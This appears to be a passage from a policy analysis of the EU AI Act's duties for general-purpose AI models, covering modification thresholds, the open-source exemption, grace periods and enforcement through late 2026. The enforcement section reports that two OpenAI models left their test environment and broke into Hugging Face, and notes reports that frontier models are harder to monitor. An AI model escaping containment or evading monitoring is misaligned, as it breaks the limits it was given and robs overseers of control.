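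Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth and the results depend less on which benchmarks the regulator picks. But profiles could miss the changes that worry critics most, such as the removal of safeguards, which may leave a model exactly as capable as before and change only which requests it refuses. The researchers suggest adding such tendencies to the profile but leave this for future work.

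Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies that are easier to measure, including compute, cost and the amount of data. Before setting a threshold for any of these, a regulator would have to test how well it predicts changes in behaviour. They propose modifying a set of models to different degrees, measuring their profiles each time, and setting a threshold only if the proxy predicts the differences. How well a proxy works will probably depend on the method and direction of the change, since removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. They did not run these experiments or suggest a threshold. The one-third rule relies on a proxy of this kind, and the Commission cites no such experiments to support it.

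Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured check for major risks that a modification might introduce. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the check found such a risk. They would usually treat fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data as insubstantial and fine-tuning on hate speech as substantial. Some changes that involve no training would also count. Letting a model search a company's ordinary archive would be insubstantial, but letting it search the files of a nuclear oversight agency could make the company a provider. The check would catch dangerous changes that use little compute, but every company that customises a model would have to do it, and two companies could easily disagree about what a major risk is.

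Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, object that dividing changes into substantial and insubstantial ones only moves the uncertainty to the word "substantial". They add that the guidelines do not clearly define a model, so a company may not know whether it has modified the model at all or only the system around it.

Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. Fine-tuning changes the model, even if it only trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. Adding standing instructions or a searchable archive changes only the system, so the nuclear agency's files would not bring anyone under the model rules. This definition would be easy to add to the guidelines, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it does not settle how large a change must be to make someone a provider.

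The Act has a test for substantial modifications of high-risk AI systems, but it is hard to apply to general-purpose ones. The test compares a change with what the provider foresaw in its original assessment of the system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) notes that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment. One of its examples is a company that uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of the new purpose, even though it has not changed the model. A company that stays under the one-third threshold can therefore still have obligations under other parts of the Act. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the paper's series, and they have an interest in where these limits are set.

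### Open-source releases

Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties and do not have to appoint a representative, but they must still meet the duties on copyright and training data. The exemption rests on the view that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing a model already makes it transparent.

To qualify, the provider must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider may not make money from granting these rights. The European Commission reads these conditions strictly:

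| Terms of release | Can the model qualify? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Users must share modified versions on the same terms | Yes |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| Extra licence needed above a certain number of monthly users | No |
| Free for academics, paid for companies | No |
| Available only on the developer's own paid or ad-funded site | No |
| Free download, with optional paid support or a premium version | Yes |
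| Users must hand over personal data | No, unless the provider uses it only for security |

A model does not qualify for the open-source exemption if its licence bars commercial use or caps the number of users, because such terms deny some people the right to use the model freely. Many developers call these releases open, but under the guidelines those developers have the same duties as the provider of a closed model. A company can sell access to a model through its own servers and still qualify, as long as anyone can also download the weights for free without buying that access.

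The rules on safety restrictions are less clear. The Commission says that the licence should not restrict use except through terms on attribution and sharing, but it also accepts terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and must not unfairly target particular users. A ban on using the model to develop weapons would probably be allowed, but a long list of uses that the developer merely dislikes might not be.

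Open-source organisations responded largely by helping developers work out whether and how the rules applied to them. Hugging Face, which runs a major repository for AI models, wrote *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* with the Linux Foundation and Mozilla. MLex's *Hugging Face releases EU AI Act guide for open-source developers* (2025) reported its release two days after the duties began to apply. The guide is for people who fine-tune models as well as those who train them, and it includes an interactive tool that helps them find out whether they are providers and which articles apply.

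Hugging Face's earlier guide, *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act*, was fairly relaxed about the Act as a whole, noting that many of the practices it requires were already common in open source. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* was more cautious, warning developers that the exemptions "are not blank cheques".

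## Which models have until August 2027, and how companies and the AI Office have acted since

The deadline for complying with the duties depends on when a model first reached the EU market. Three dates matter:

- 2 August 2025: the duties began to apply. A provider that places a new general-purpose model on the EU market from this date on must comply from the day of release.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines.
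- 2 August 2027: providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date, under Article 111(3) of the Act.

People often confuse the last two because they use "grace period" for both. The AI Office wrote in April 2025 that fines would start "after a grace period of one year". When enforcement began, The Next Web ran a headline saying the grace period was over (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). That was true of the year without fines, but providers of older models still have until August 2027.

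Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above 500 million euros. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million, while one with a turnover of 50 million could be fined up to 15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

From August 2025 the Commission could already designate models as posing systemic risk and rule on providers' attempts to rebut that classification. It also expected any company that had trained or was planning a model with systemic risk, but had not yet released it, to notify the Commission by 16 August 2025. In the guidelines, the Commission says it will use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date", meaning 2 August 2026. A company that released a model in September 2025 without documentation but was fully compliant by July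 2026 therefore seems unlikely to be fined, although the guidelines don't guarantee this.

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not move any of the three dates. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The same article describes a separate transition period for AI systems rather than models. Providers of systems that generate content had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output if the systems were on the market before 2 August 2026.

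### What the older models are excused from

The guidelines don't require providers of older models to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material where this is impossible for things done in the past, where some information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. For example, a company that trained a model in 2022 may not know exactly what it trained on, and it cannot go back and respect a copyright notice that its web crawler ignored. The provider has to use its copyright policy and training summary to disclose and justify each gap.

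Even with this relief, the provider must write the policy, the summary and the technical documentation by August 2027. It can leave information out of the summary, but it must state what is missing and why. The guidelines don't specify how much work is disproportionate, so a company that kept poor records could have less to do than one that kept good ones.

Newer models don't get this relief. Instead, the Commission offered to help their providers and asked any that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. It promised "particular consideration" to companies that had never released a model with systemic risk. It also said it would take into account that there are still few outside model evaluators and that their methods are inconsistent.

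### When a new release counts as an old model

AI companies usually modify a model after releasing it, by training it further or shrinking it, and sell the results under new names. Applying Article 111(3) therefore requires a rule for deciding when a model is still the same one. The guidelines set out three steps for this.

1. Find the large pre-training run. This is the main training run, on a large amount of data, that gives the model its general abilities. Small experimental runs before it don't count.
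2. Include everything that the same provider, or someone working for it, later develops from that run. All of it is one model, whether the work happens before or after release.
3. Check whether the provider had placed that model on the EU market before 2 August 2025. If so, the grace period covers the model's "entire lifecycle", including later versions.

The guidelines give no worked examples for the grace period, but these cases follow from the rule and from the Act's definition of placing on the market:

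| Case | When must the provider comply? |
|---|---|
| Released in the EU in June 2025 and never changed | By 2 August 2027 |
| The same provider trains that model further and releases the result in 2026 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Pre-trained in spring 2025, first released in September 2025 | On release |
| Released in the US in May 2025 and in the EU in October 2025 | On release in the EU |
| New pre-training run, sold under an old product name | On release |
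| Another company modifies an old model in 2026 and crosses the one-third line | On release of the modified model |

The last row is an inference from the guidelines, which do not state it explicitly. They treat such a company as the provider of the modified model, and a modified model first released in 2026 was not on the market before August 2025.

The AI Office proposed a rule in April, which it later dropped, that would have produced different results. A provider's own later work would have created a "distinct model" if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A separate test for the systemic-risk duties required the work to change the systemic risk significantly, which the AI Office would have presumed above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

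Suppose a company pre-trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, released it in the EU, and used another 10^24 FLOP to train a new version for 2026. Under the April draft, the new version would have been a distinct model for the documentation and copyright duties, but probably the same model for the systemic-risk duties. The draft did not specify how this affected the grace period, but a distinct model first released in 2026 was very unlikely to have qualified. Under the July text, the company has until August 2027 to comply with both sets of duties.

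The final rule sets no upper limit on how much compute a company can use to train its own model further. The company in the example could use 7 × 10^24 FLOP and keep the grace period. An outside company that did the same training would have to comply at once, because it would have used more than a third of the original compute.

Because the original model poses systemic risk, that outside company would have to carry out a full risk assessment in 2026, while the original provider could wait until August 2027 to do its own. The original provider would not yet have to supply documentation either, so the outside company might have to assess a model it knows little about. Firms that only build products on older models also can't yet count on getting documentation.

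The rule also leaves some cases unclear. The European Commission reads "model" broadly because, it says, distillation and the merging of weights make it hard to tell where one model ends. A small model trained from scratch on an old model's outputs has arguably had its own large pre-training run and is therefore new. If a company merges an old model with a new one, the guidelines don't say which lifecycle the result belongs to. In April the AI Office said explicitly that another large pre-training run by the same company creates a distinct model. The July guidelines only imply this, and they don't say when continued training on trillions of new tokens becomes a second pre-training run.

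### The GPT-5 test

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. In August, the Brussels news outlet Euractiv reported that the model lacked the required summary of its training data.

Whether that was a breach depends on whether OpenAI carried out a new pre-training run for GPT-5. If it did, the summary was due on the day of release. If it built GPT-5 on the run behind a model already available in the EU, such as GPT-4o, the summary is not due until August 2027.

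OpenAI did not say in its launch materials whether GPT-5 was a new model or a further-trained version of an older one. It described GPT-5 as a system that combines a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, so the answer could differ between components. OpenAI's developer documentation gives GPT-5's knowledge cutoff as September 2024, about a year later than GPT-4o's. OpenAI therefore used newer data, but it could have added that data by continuing to train an old model. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed and widely deployed a new full-scale pre-training run since GPT-4o. If that is right, GPT-5 probably keeps the grace period, but the claim comes from outside OpenAI, which has strong reasons to keep such information private.

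Under the April draft, GPT-5 would almost certainly have been a distinct model whatever it was built on, because a frontier lab can reach the draft's threshold of 3 × 10^21 FLOP with a modest round of further training. Under the July rule, the public cannot tell from a release date whether a company is late, but the AI Office can now find out by demanding the technical documentation or asking OpenAI directly.

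### Calls for delay, and who signed the Code

Much of what AI companies said publicly in July 2025 was about the AI Act as a whole or the Code of Practice, so we can learn little from it about their views on the compute thresholds or the lifecycle rule.

On 3 July 2025, before either document was published, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems by two years. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause and "no grace period". The EU later delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

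Meta announced on 18 July, the day the guidelines came out, that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Refusing to sign did not change Meta's duties under the Act.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral were among the companies that had signed the whole Code by the start of August. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, and raised concerns about departures from EU copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

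Under the guidelines, the Commission will focus on checking that companies that sign the Code follow it, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter, so xAI has to show by other means how it meets the documentation and copyright duties. Companies that have not signed the Code should compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

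That makes signing attractive even to a company that dislikes parts of the Code. But signing doesn't help with the questions of scope, and it doesn't change a model's deadline.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels on 2 August as the world's top AI regulator. The AI Office opened a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on others' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. Mätzler says that the office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and that it had been very cooperative with providers until then.

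The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. The AI Office expected companies to have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

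Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients, but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them. The safety questions covered:

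- how the company protects its models and hardware, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outside
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It wrote to developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions. Many had published only cursory information or none at all, Euractiv reported. For some of them, the summary may not be due yet, because all their models go back to pre-training runs released in the EU before August 2025. If the Commission ever publishes the results of its requests, they should show how many companies rely on this lifecycle rule.

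Companies are required by law to answer. If one does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

The requests followed several security incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. According to Euractiv, OpenAI did notify the EU of the hack under the Act, so the complaint may be about timing. By 12 October the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of their models, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit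 über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported.

These incidents raise a question of scope that the Commission did not foresee in its guidelines. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so a company could argue that an unreleased model is outside the rules, whatever it does.

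The Commission can reply that, under the lifecycle rule, the escaped model is the same model as the one already on sale if it is a later version of it, so the provider has to assess its risks throughout development. The Commission can also point to recital 97, under which models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But if the earlier version was on the EU market before August 2025, the provider has until August 2027 to comply by the same reasoning. The Commission's case is strongest for a new version of a model that first came out after August 2025, and weakest for a model from a new pre-training run that nobody outside the company has used.

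In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

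The procedure for fines is not yet final. Under draft rules from October, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies under investigation could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted that critics in October called enforcement too slow and also criticised the resources behind it. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders, asking that the Commission follow its requests with evaluations and, if needed, market removal and fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers report about their compute and test results, because the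 strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

Press accounts up to the start of December 2026 describe requests for information but no formal proceedings or fines against a model provider. This roughly fits the "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" that the Commission promised in the guidelines.
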